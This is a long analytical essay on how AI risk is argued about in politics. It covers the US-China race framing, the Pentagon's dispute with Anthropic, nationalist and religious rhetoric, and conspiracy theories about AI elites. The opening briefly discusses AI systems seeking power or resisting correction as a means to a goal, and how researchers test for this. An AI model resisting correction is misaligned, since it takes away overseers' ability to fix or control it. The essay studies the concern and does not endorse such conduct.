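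Grba sees no reason to believe that software built to pursue a fixed goal would, without human input, think of domination and adopt it as its ultimate purpose. But the usual worry is that a system would seek power or avoid correction as a means to some other goal. Researchers can test for this by giving AI systems tasks in which resisting correction would help them succeed, and watching what they do.

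*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* also separates the origin of a warning from its truth. It compares the philosopher Toby Ord's claims about AI with the end-time predictions of some evangelical Christians, and blames religious ways of thinking for a long series of failed forecasts about AI. Such a record is fair evidence against a forecaster, but the essay argues that people can discuss the dangers of AI without the religious story, and concludes that AI poses "a very real risk to humanity".

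## The race with China and tests of national loyalty

Supporters of faster AI development often respond to a warning by asking whom it helps, just as critics of AI risk thinking often ask where it came from. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history published in the online AI magazine Transformer. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that Chinese propagandists wanted Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers such as Sanders were "walking right into it". Neither criticism addressed whether cooperation would make AI safer.

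The frame of an AI race presents AI development as a contest between nations, usually the United States and China, that one of them must win. Once a speaker has named the rival, he can equate delay with defeat. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, quotes a warning that delay would "push all of the risk onto the next generation of Americans". Anyone who asks for more testing then seems to be helping the rival, whatever their intentions. Listeners start judging that person's loyalty instead of asking whether the tests are needed.

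The argument is weakest where it equates delay with defeat. A short delay may lose a sprint, but it doesn't usually keep a country from getting a technology later, as happened with electricity. Delay is as harmful as the race comparison implies only if the first country to build very powerful AI could stop all others from catching up. Some people believe this, but they need to argue for it. Even if they are right, a safety rule could help a rival slightly and still be worth having. An official can estimate that a rule would delay American companies by two months, and weigh that against the accidents it would prevent, without accusing its supporters of disloyalty.

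People can also make the accusation instead of answering local complaints. The investor Kevin O'Leary has said that China funds the movement against data centres in the United States. Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* calls this false and says that Fox News had to retract its coverage of his claims. The group belongs to that movement, so it is defending itself. Even proof of Chinese funding wouldn't show that residents were wrong about noise, water or electricity bills.

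### From the missile gap to the "yellow peril"

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Cold War. Commentators compare Chinese advances in AI to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and call for a new Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. These comparisons recall contests that the United States won, but they leave out its mistakes. American leaders wrongly feared that Nazi Germany was ahead in building a bomb, and later that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. These fears led the country to build more weapons than it needed.

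In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney of the University of Cambridge argues that the AI race frame also draws on two older ideas about Asia. The first is "yellow peril", the racist fear that East Asian peoples will overrun or dominate the West, which helped to justify the laws that shut most Chinese immigrants out of the United States from 1882. The second, newer idea is techno-orientalism, a term David Morley and Kevin Robins coined in 1995 for the way Westerners imagined a technologically advanced Japan as a place that had reached the future first and whose people were like machines.

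These ideas have had violent consequences. In 1982, when American carmakers were losing sales to Japan, two white car workers in Detroit beat to death Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman who had nothing to do with Japan or its cars. McInerney quotes their justification: "It's because of you we're out of work".

Criticism of the Chinese state is often justified. Its police use technology to monitor and repress Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, and anyone may condemn that or refuse to sell the state the equipment. Criticism becomes suspicion of Chinese people when the speaker infers motives from ancestry or culture instead of citing what a government or company did. McInerney gives the example of a journalist who traced China's supposed advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote that its citizens accept surveillance with a "docility" that surprises Westerners. The claim about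 docility is also inaccurate, since people in China have campaigned against facial recognition in housing estates and public places. In 2018 the director of the FBI called China a "whole-of-society" threat. A Chinese student has no way to show that she is not part of a threat described like that, and such suspicion has affected researchers of Chinese descent.

*China in Global Tech Discourse*, by Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak, also criticises accounts that treat China as a monolith and contrast it with a "democratic West". A general went further in 2023, saying that Americans have a moral compass because theirs is a "Judeo-Christian society". A rival can change its policies but not its ancestors' religion, so tracing values to that religion makes negotiation look pointless.

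McInerney collected her examples through news alerts and chose the articles she thought relevant, so they show that racial language exists but not how common it is. Some of her readings are also strained, such as when she finds traces of scientific racism in comparisons between an arms race and the way predators and prey evolve together. Biologists use that comparison about animals, and it works for any two competitors. Americans also spoke of arms races and missile gaps when their rival was the Soviet Union, whose leaders were white, so this framing doesn't depend on racism, though racism can make it more persuasive.

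### How the race story reached the White House

Researchers warned about this language almost as soon as it appeared. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the danger of an actual race from the danger of talking about one. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. *Killer Apps* (2019), published by the Washington defence think tank CNAS, argued that falling behind was a smaller danger than believing in a race, because that belief would lead countries to deploy unsafe systems.

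The story of an AI race with China began with a real document, the Chinese State Council's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer describes how American companies then used that story. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and asked for billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, used the same rivalry to argue for more military spending and won large contracts.

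In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on the export of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Some of its officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence might arrive soon and suddenly, and would give whoever developed it first a lasting advantage.

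The Trump administration still described AI as a race but reversed much of the policy. David Sacks, then its AI adviser, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to use American chips than for China to learn to make its own. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It calls for fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres and more military use. Officials thus used the race to justify selling chips after the previous administration had used it to justify withholding them, so a listener can accept that America must win without knowing which policy would help.

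Companies have used the frame most consistently against regulation. AI Now Institute's *US China AI Race*, published in 2023 by a research group critical of the technology industry, follows it through several disputes:

- **Competition law.** Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 hearing included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 twelve former security officials warned that antitrust bills would hurt America in its contest with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to.
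- **Privacy.** A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected that a federal privacy bill could hold American companies back in the "global race" over AI.
- **Public money.** Proposals to give researchers access to computing power would probably have meant renting it from the same few companies.

China's regulation of its own companies weakens the first two arguments. While American companies were warning that antitrust enforcement would help their Chinese rivals, Beijing was fining Alibaba and Tencent under Chinese competition law. It has also passed data protection laws. These measures may mainly strengthen the state's control over business, but they contradict the claim that Chinese companies face no restrictions.

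Opponents of AI safety rules later made the same argument. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the 2025 plan mentioned China more than 30 times, Transformer found, and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, called the story "really convenient" because it "evokes nationalism and a red scare trope", according to AI Now Institute's *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*.

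Transformer has a potential conflict of interest, which it discloses, because its main funder also financed two of the research centres that it credits with influence over Biden's chip policy. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it doesn't independently confirm his earlier warning. It also acknowledges that some advocates of the race are sincere. Even when a company repeats a story for profit, the story may be true.

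### Threats and risks in 25 documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied this language more systematically in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where "securitization" means presenting an issue as a security threat. They collected 25 texts from US government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and the New York Times). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together, and then interpreted the passages in context.

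They found two ways of talking about security. In the first, the speaker names an enemy, stresses urgency and asks for exceptional powers. In the second, the speaker describes possible harms that may have no enemy behind them and asks for precautions, such as monitoring and safety margins. The table shows the contrast between two official documents, giving each code's share of all the labels in each document.

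| Code | Security commission's report (2019) | Biden's executive order (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report, from the body that Schmidt chaired, also mentioned China 696 times.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute talk of enemies mainly to rivalry between great powers and to military institutions, whose job is to look for threats. Civilian agencies already have tools for regulating products, so they tend to describe AI as another risk to manage. Scientists more often describe a danger to humanity, as in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the threat-based government documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider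 the influence of party unproven.

A government that sees AI as a weapon in a contest may spend more on it, take fewer precautions and find it harder to sign treaties. In an extreme case, it might attack a rival's data centres to stop it from completing a decisive system. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

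National rivalry can also make everyone safer by accident. If Washington makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies, terrorists will find those models harder to steal too. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its enemies, which made the world safer. The study therefore concludes that the effect depends more on what a speaker presents as the threat and which measures he proposes than on whether he wants to protect a nation or humanity. It recommends handling most AI risks through ordinary politics, as governments do with medicines and aircraft, though it suggests that compulsory government control of every powerful system would probably require treating AI as a security matter first.

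Twenty-five texts are too few to represent American debate. The two documents in the table come from bodies with different jobs, and one was published before ChatGPT's release and the other after, so the difference between them could have several causes. The theory holds that securitization succeeds only when an audience accepts it, and counting words in speeches can't show whether anyone did.

### The case for competing

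The frame has survived partly because some of it is accurate. AI already has military uses. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). An army that plans faster or finds more flaws in its enemy's software has an advantage, and leaders in both China and America know this. People in Taiwan and dissidents in Shanghai have good reason to care which government controls the strongest AI systems.

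There is evidence that export controls have at least partly worked. At a Johns Hopkins University debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek as saying that its problem had never been money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". He has no obvious reason to flatter American policy. Gorman also quoted an estimate that Chinese developers have to use twice as much power to get the same results, and her side said the United States had "significant hard computing power advantages".

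A lead in computing power doesn't guarantee a lead in models. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said it showed that the race was "very competitive". American laboratories could lose their lead if they stopped for a year and Chinese ones didn't, which is a serious objection to a long pause by one country alone.

The race with China is a weaker objection to a month of testing, or to a pause that both countries observe. Chinese laboratories might also slow down if American ones stopped, because they may be learning from American models. Povolny, in *Discourse About the AI Race Is Devolving Into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, thinks it likely that DeepSeek's R1 model benefited from larger models, allegedly including OpenAI's. And being ahead wouldn't protect Americans from a system that its makers couldn't control.

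### What China's leaders say they want

Transformer found little support in Chinese policy for the strongest version of the race frame, that China is racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main plan for the technology, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It concentrates on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's scarce computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

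Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, want to build AGI, but they have much less to spend than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build it, and several prominent ones think that general intelligence needs a body and can't come from ever larger language models.

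Published plans are imperfect evidence of intentions, because a government can keep a military project secret. But people who say that China is racing towards AGI also rely on public documents, such as the 2017 plan, and they should consider the later ones too.

Chinese leaders have their own national story. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces China's approach to AI partly to a past in which scientific progress helped save the country from foreign attack and internal collapse. A Chinese engineer who hears American officials promise "global dominance" can read the promise in light of that history, even without government propaganda. Povolny argues that the Communist Party exploited DeepSeek's success to advertise Chinese prowess, while the Trump administration exploited it to justify spending on AI as if for a war.

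American rhetoric about the AI race can weaken the people in China who argue for caution. When the US plan *Winning the Race* came out, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai. She heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's first line made things very hard for people promoting safety guardrails in China. Advocates of caution face tests of loyalty in both countries, and boasts from one country are used as evidence against them in the other.

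Even so, the Chinese government has acknowledged the danger. In October 2023 it launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to remain under human control. The following month China, the United States and more than 20 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether or not anyone intended it.

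By signing the declaration, China recognised that AI poses a risk of catastrophe. This weakens two popular claims: that Beijing will never take the danger seriously, as some Americans say, and that China regards AI as just another useful technology, like electricity. But the declaration isn't a binding treaty, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the leader to slow down. Negotiators could find out how much China's signature means by proposing limits that both sides can verify.

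### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has supported the race with China more than most companies that warn about AI. Amodei has called for tighter export controls and proposed that a group of allied countries build powerful AI first. Yet in 2026 the US government treated his company as a danger to national security after a disagreement over two limits on the use of Claude.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's contracts for military work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a person deciding. Officials did not object at first. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, they cleared it for top secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

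That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei wrote to officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense), met him on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use a law for essential industries to force it to provide Claude without limits. The second threat implied that the armed forces needed a company that the first treated as a danger to them.

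The dispute over contract terms then became one about Anthropic's loyalty to the country. At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", wrote that its selfishness was putting American lives at risk, and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing business with it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer later told judges the government usually reserves the label "supply chain risk" for companies from countries it regards as adversaries.

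Alongside its insults, the Pentagon had a reasonable concern. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) stresses the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. In a democracy, elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the country fights. But according to the California court, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its written limits on Claude and couldn't see how the military used the model. The Pentagon could also buy from another company.

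Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California. The government had first argued that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude after delivery, but it backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. Lin found that the only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was "trust", which officials said they had lost because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She ruled that punishing a company for its criticism was unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, though the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

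The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the government on the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing the financial harm to "a single private company" against interference with the supply of AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in MeriTalk). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to conclude that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk. Judge Neomi Rao joined his opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists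 it as still open in November.

The rulings conflict less than they seem. A company can have no access to a model it has delivered and still shape the next version, as every AI company does. The judges differed more over how far to defer to officials who say they don't trust a supplier. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to choose whom to kill, which was Amodei's original point. Testing would be a better way to settle that question than investigating his patriotism.

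### A nationalist case for caution

People on the other side of the argument can also appeal to loyalty. In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, spoke in Washington at the National Conservatism conference, whose roughly 1,200 attendees included senior members of the Trump administration. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) gives the full text. He observes that most campaigners for AI safety lean left and have neglected possible allies in the governing party.

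He told the audience that artificial superintelligence would ruin five things they cared about: human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent little time on extinction because he had found that many people consider it too speculative. Instead he described what would happen if everything went as AI companies hope. Machines would do all the work, so husbands would no longer be breadwinners and every family would depend on welfare. AI tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area. Developers, whom he described as mostly atheists, would worship a "sand-god" made of silicon. He asked conservatives to treat the people building superintelligence as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

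Miller accepted the loyalty test but changed who fails it. The test usually casts people who build AI quickly as patriots and those who urge delay as helping China. In Miller's version, patriots stop AI and the executives who build it betray the country. He made the same accusation in person when, according to *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, he told Palantir's chief technology officer, a panelist, that the AI industry shares "virtually no ideological overlap" with national conservatism.

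He also answered the argument that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. He said the two countries are racing off a cliff, not up a mountain, and can "easily" agree to stop once both see this. Simple game theory shows what such an agreement would need. Suppose that winning the race is worth +10 to a country, losing it −10, and a catastrophe −100 to each. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table shows one country's average result for two estimates of the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, whoever builds it.

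| What the two countries do | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival stops | +4.5 | −12 |
| It stops, the rival races | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |

At a 5% risk, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both would be tempted to break a ban. With these values, the temptation disappears above about 9%, so Miller is right that at 20% neither would gain by cheating while the other kept its word. Even at 20%, though, a country that expects its rival to race does slightly less badly by racing too (−20 instead of −28). Stopping therefore requires both governments to believe that the danger is high and that the other side will stop. Inspectors can help with the second belief, but constant talk of an enemy who will never slow down makes it harder to sustain.

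*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, includes warnings that describing AI development as a race could become self-fulfilling, according to the summary in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Each country races because it expects the other to, and sees the other's effort as proof that it was right.

Miller's talk uses some ugly comparisons to reach its audience. He told people who worry about immigrants "out-breeding our native populations" to wait until they saw how quickly AIs can copy themselves. Software does copy itself faster than people have children, but by making the comparison he also endorses the fear of being outbred, which is close to the replacement theory. He could have made the point about copying without mentioning immigrants. An audience that has learned to see AI as a foreign invader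 may also prefer to build an American AI for protection.

The language may also drive away allies. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the published text, had expected to welcome an appeal to conservatives' own values. He objected that much of the talk demonised everyone connected with AI, including many of those who have worked hardest to make it safe, and that sympathetic listeners would learn to ignore them. Miller replied that moral stigma is the main power campaigners have, and that technical safety work often just makes companies look responsible. Stigma might discourage some people from joining an AI company. But the treaty he wants would need inspectors who understand how these systems work, and many of them would have to come from the field he asks conservatives to shun.

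## The story that elites plan to replace humanity with machines

At the conference where Geoffrey Miller called the builders of superintelligence traitors, the conservative activist Rachel Bovard said that transhumanism came "straight from the pathetic boardrooms of hell". Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* reports that she compared it to the serpent's promise in Eden that people would be as gods. Bovard welcomes AI as a tool in medicine and research. Her religious language expresses a moral objection, which listeners can accept without believing in any plot.

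Other speakers claim that a small elite took control of money and governments, used the Covid-19 pandemic to gain power over people's bodies, and is now building machines so that it will no longer need other humans. Most of this story is older than modern AI.

### Engineers, financiers and vaccines

Technocracy is rule by technical experts, and in the 1930s it was also the name of a North American movement. Its leader, Howard Scott, argued during the Great Depression that machines were permanently destroying jobs. He wanted engineers to run the continent and to replace money with energy certificates that people could spend but not save. The movement became a craze in the winter of 1932–33. Newspapers lost interest within months, partly because Scott had exaggerated his credentials, but members in grey uniforms kept the movement going for years.

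The technocrats wanted to replace politicians, not humanity, and they explained their plan in pamphlets and at rallies. Later writers claimed that international bodies such as the Trilateral Commission, a discussion group that David Rockefeller founded in 1973, were secretly carrying out the plan. Believers also cite the fact that Elon Musk's grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, was a leading Canadian technocrat, but Haldeman's politics are poor evidence of what Musk's companies are doing now.

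"Globalist" can simply mean someone who favours free trade and international institutions. In conspiracy theories it means a member of a rootless group that secretly controls governments, an image that comes largely from antisemitism. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, first published in Russia in 1903, consists of forged minutes of meetings at which Jewish leaders supposedly planned to rule the world. In 1921 The Times of London showed that the forger had copied much of it from a French satire about Napoleon III that had nothing to do with Jews. The *Protocols* still spread widely, in the United States partly through Henry Ford's newspaper. Later writers often replaced "Jews" with "international bankers" or "globalists" and kept the rest. Someone who uses the word may not know this history, but some listeners will recognise it.

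Many American evangelicals have a separate reason to fear a world government. They believe the Bible prophesies that the Antichrist will lead one. In the best-selling *Left Behind* novels, he becomes secretary-general of the United Nations.

The pandemic brought these fears together. Some people falsely claimed that vaccines contained microchips or altered human DNA. Others blamed 5G phone signals for the disease and attacked phone masts in Britain. RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), by the behavioural scientist Douglas Yeung, predicted that AI would attract similar theories. Nobody can fully explain how an AI system reaches its answers, and people already distrust the large companies and government agencies that control it.

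Yeung proposed countering such theories with reassuring messages based on scientific agreement. This approach worked better for vaccines than it would for AI, because scientists agree that the vaccines contain no microchips but disagree about whether people will keep control of AI. Telling the public that experts see no danger would be false, and believers could cite the false claim as proof of a cover-up.

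### How Steve Bannon joined the parts

Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, hosts the podcast War Room. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, collected clips from the show's February 2021 broadcasts in *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory*. In one, Bannon's guest Andrew Torba, who ran the social network Gab, said that Silicon Valley elites think they are "a superior race". He claimed they wanted to put chips in people's brains and wrists, and that this would turn ordinary people into "digital serfs".

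Six days later, Bannon promised to show how transhumanism "interconnects" with the creation of the coronavirus in a Wuhan laboratory. He then called transhumanism "a religion of the technocratic elite", whose members want "eternal life", and said that Trump's supporters were paying for it without knowing. He recommended *Homo Deus*, a book by Yuval Noah Harari, who later, at Davos, compared AIs to immigrants. Harari had described possible futures and was careful not to predict them, but Bannon presented them as already under way.

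Some intelligence agencies think the virus probably came from a laboratory. But an accidental leak would not be part of a plan, and even a deliberate one would not be evidence about the purpose of AI. Bannon connected the virus to AI by blaming the same people for both.

Joe Allen, a former concert rigger, discussed transhumanism on War Room for about five years. Bannon wrote the foreword to his book, *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* (2023). The word "war" implies an enemy who means to do harm, whereas most transhumanists think they are offering people longer and better lives. *Resist the Technocracy!*, published in Salvo, a Christian magazine that Allen wrote for, describes broadcasts in which he called Musk a "Trojan Tesla" with an army of robots hiding inside. He also attacked Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, for seeing Covid-19 as an "opportunity"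 to merge the physical, digital and biological worlds. Schwab did write in such terms, but he did so openly, in published books.

In 2025 Bannon called the leaders of AI companies, including Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the "four horsemen of the apocalypse". He said they were building AI for money, power and "their own efforts for eternal life". Allen told Salon that he didn't think Bannon meant the horsemen literally, but that Bannon was more literal than Allen himself about transhumanism being blasphemy. Bannon also told Blaze Media that "we are summoning the demon", the same words Musk had used in 2014 to warn about losing control of AI.

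Parts of Bannon's account are accurate. The table separates them from what the story of a hidden plan adds.

| Subject | Documented | Added by the story |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing humanity | A few technologists openly welcome successors | AI executives in general share this aim and hide it |
| Work | Companies say they want to automate most of it | They want people to be poor and obedient |
| Long life | Some technology investors fund research on ageing | They are building AI so that they can live forever at everyone else's expense |
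| Covid-19 | Schwab called the pandemic an opportunity | The elite created or used it to prepare for rule by machines |

Keeping a plan of this size secret would be difficult. Suppose that n people know about it and that each has a probability p of revealing it in any given year. The chance that it stays secret for t years is:

Chance of secrecy = (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If each person who knows a secret has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in any given year, ten people have about a 95% chance of keeping it for five years, but a thousand people have less than a 1% chance. So a few executives could well hide a bad test result, while an industry-wide plan to replace humanity would probably leak. A believer can reply that only a handful of people know the real purpose, but they would have to steer thousands of engineers, investors and officials who were working for something else.

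The leaders of AI companies are also unlikely to be secret partners. They poach each other's staff and sue each other. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of its founders' private emails, which show them quarrelling over who would control artificial general intelligence. The quarrel is a good reason to worry about concentrated power, but it is evidence of rivalry rather than a common plan.

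### Data centres as places to replace humanity

In July 2026 the website Natural News, which has a long record of false health claims, published *The Death Centers*, an article about a book that presents data centres as part of the plot. According to the article, the book claims that companies are building them for "gestating a superintelligence designed to replace humanity" rather than to serve customers. The book also claims that "social digital twins", simulations of whole populations, are being used to test how to make real people comply.

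The article's tags include 5G, depopulation and Project Blue Beam. Project Blue Beam is a 1990s theory that NASA and the United Nations would use holograms to fake a religious event and bring in a world government. A reader who follows the tags goes from AI to 5G and then to world government without finding any evidence that connects them.

Several companies do say they want to build superintelligence, and they train their most capable models in data centres. Engineers also use digital twins, computer models of things such as jet engines, and researchers simulate populations to study traffic or disease. The book adds the claims that the purpose of this work is to replace humanity and that serving customers is a cover. But the customers are real, and Jon Stokes, who wrote the Blaze Media article and runs an AI company, says the servers his business relies on are always overloaded. Data centres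 also do a lot of work unrelated to advanced AI, such as streaming films and processing online orders.

A company can serve customers while building something dangerous. But the Natural News story assumes that a superintelligence would do what its makers want, so it leaves out the loss of control that most AI safety researchers fear.

People who live near data centres have objections that don't depend on this story. Stokes cites an estimate that American data centres used over 4% of the country's electricity in 2024, and growing demand can raise other customers' bills. He considers the worry about water mostly unfounded because data centres use only about 0.2% of the freshwater the country consumes. But a national average can hide a local shortage, so assessing the risk to a dry town requires figures for its own supply.

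### From lost jobs to deliberate dependence

Dow's example of a conspiracy theory, in which AI companies abolish jobs to make citizens depend on a basic income, can be written as six claims:

1. AI can do work that employers now pay people to do. This is already happening. Salesforce, for example, replaced 4,000 customer support workers with AI, according to Blaze Media.
2. AI companies want to automate most paid work. OpenAI says so in its definition of artificial general intelligence: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
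3. If they succeed, many people will lose their wages. This is a forecast, but Amodei has made a similar one. In 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.
4. People without wages will depend on the government or on whoever owns the AI. That is likely unless they own shares in the companies or find new work.
5. The companies can see this coming. Amodei has said that democracy relies on ordinary people having economic leverage, and that losing it would be "really bad".
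6. The companies are building AI in order to make people dependent.

The fact that elites foresee dependence doesn't show that they intend it. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt, but she doesn't drill to cause pain. AI companies expect to make a lot of money by automating work, which is enough to explain why they do it.

Amodei's statement that "we don't want that" doesn't settle the question, because a plotter would say the same. A better test would be to see how AI companies responded if a government proposed, at no cost to them, to give every citizen an income that no company or official could take away. A company that wanted money would have no reason to object, while one that wanted dependent citizens would fight the plan.

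The worry about dependence is reasonable even if there is no plot. A bookkeeper who loses her job to software needs help with her rent whether or not anyone planned it. But the remedy depends on the cause. Exposing a few villains might solve the problem if they were responsible for it. If the cause is competition for profit, whoever replaced them would do the same, and the bookkeeper would gain more from changes to taxes, ownership or unemployment insurance.

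### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data analysis company Palantir, portrays people who want to restrain technology as the danger. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in 2025. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’* draws on transcripts checked against recordings. According to SpaceDaily, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Reason (2025) reports that he also named Nick Bostrom among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

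Thiel's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Fear of nuclear war, climate change or AI makes people willing to give up freedom for safety.
2. Only a government with power over the whole world could stop a dangerous technology everywhere.
3. Nobody could escape such a government or compete with it.
4. So the Antichrist will come to power by promising to save people from catastrophe, and those who spread alarm are preparing the way for him.

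The third step raises a serious danger. A worldwide tyranny might last a very long time, and scholars of existential risk have studied it as a catastrophe in its own right. Thiel made the comparison himself when he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that people should also consider "another type of a bad singularity", as quoted in d'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*. Some of the people he names have proposed strong measures. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to survive if some invention made mass murder easy, and Yudkowsky wants an international ban on superintelligence that governments would enforce by military means if necessary.

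The second step is much weaker. Countries have banned chemical weapons and agreed to inspections without forming a world government. A national law requiring companies to test AI models is even further from a global state. Yudkowsky also wants to stop one technology, not all science.

According to Fortune (2026), Thiel sees the legionnaires, who include climate activists and AI safety researchers, as serving the Antichrist's purposes without being consciously sinister. His story therefore lacks the secret plot that would make it a conspiracy theory in Dow's sense, but it is just as hard to disprove as one. Thiel draws on a tale by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov in which the Antichrist wins people over by bringing peace. If a promise of safety is a sign of the Antichrist, a sincere and well-argued safety proposal looks more suspicious than a bad one.

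The same signs can fit Thiel as well as Yudkowsky, so people can't use them to identify whom to fear. After Thiel gave another four lectures in Nashville in autumn 2026, Smiley (2026) argued in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that Thiel had made a case for himself, because he has extreme wealth, influence and technology that helps governments watch their citizens.

According to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, Yudkowsky replied that authorities from several Christian denominations had found Thiel's views incompatible with ordinary Christian belief. That may matter to Christians, but it doesn't answer the political argument. People concerned about world government could instead ask for treaties that limit what inspectors may do and allow countries to withdraw.

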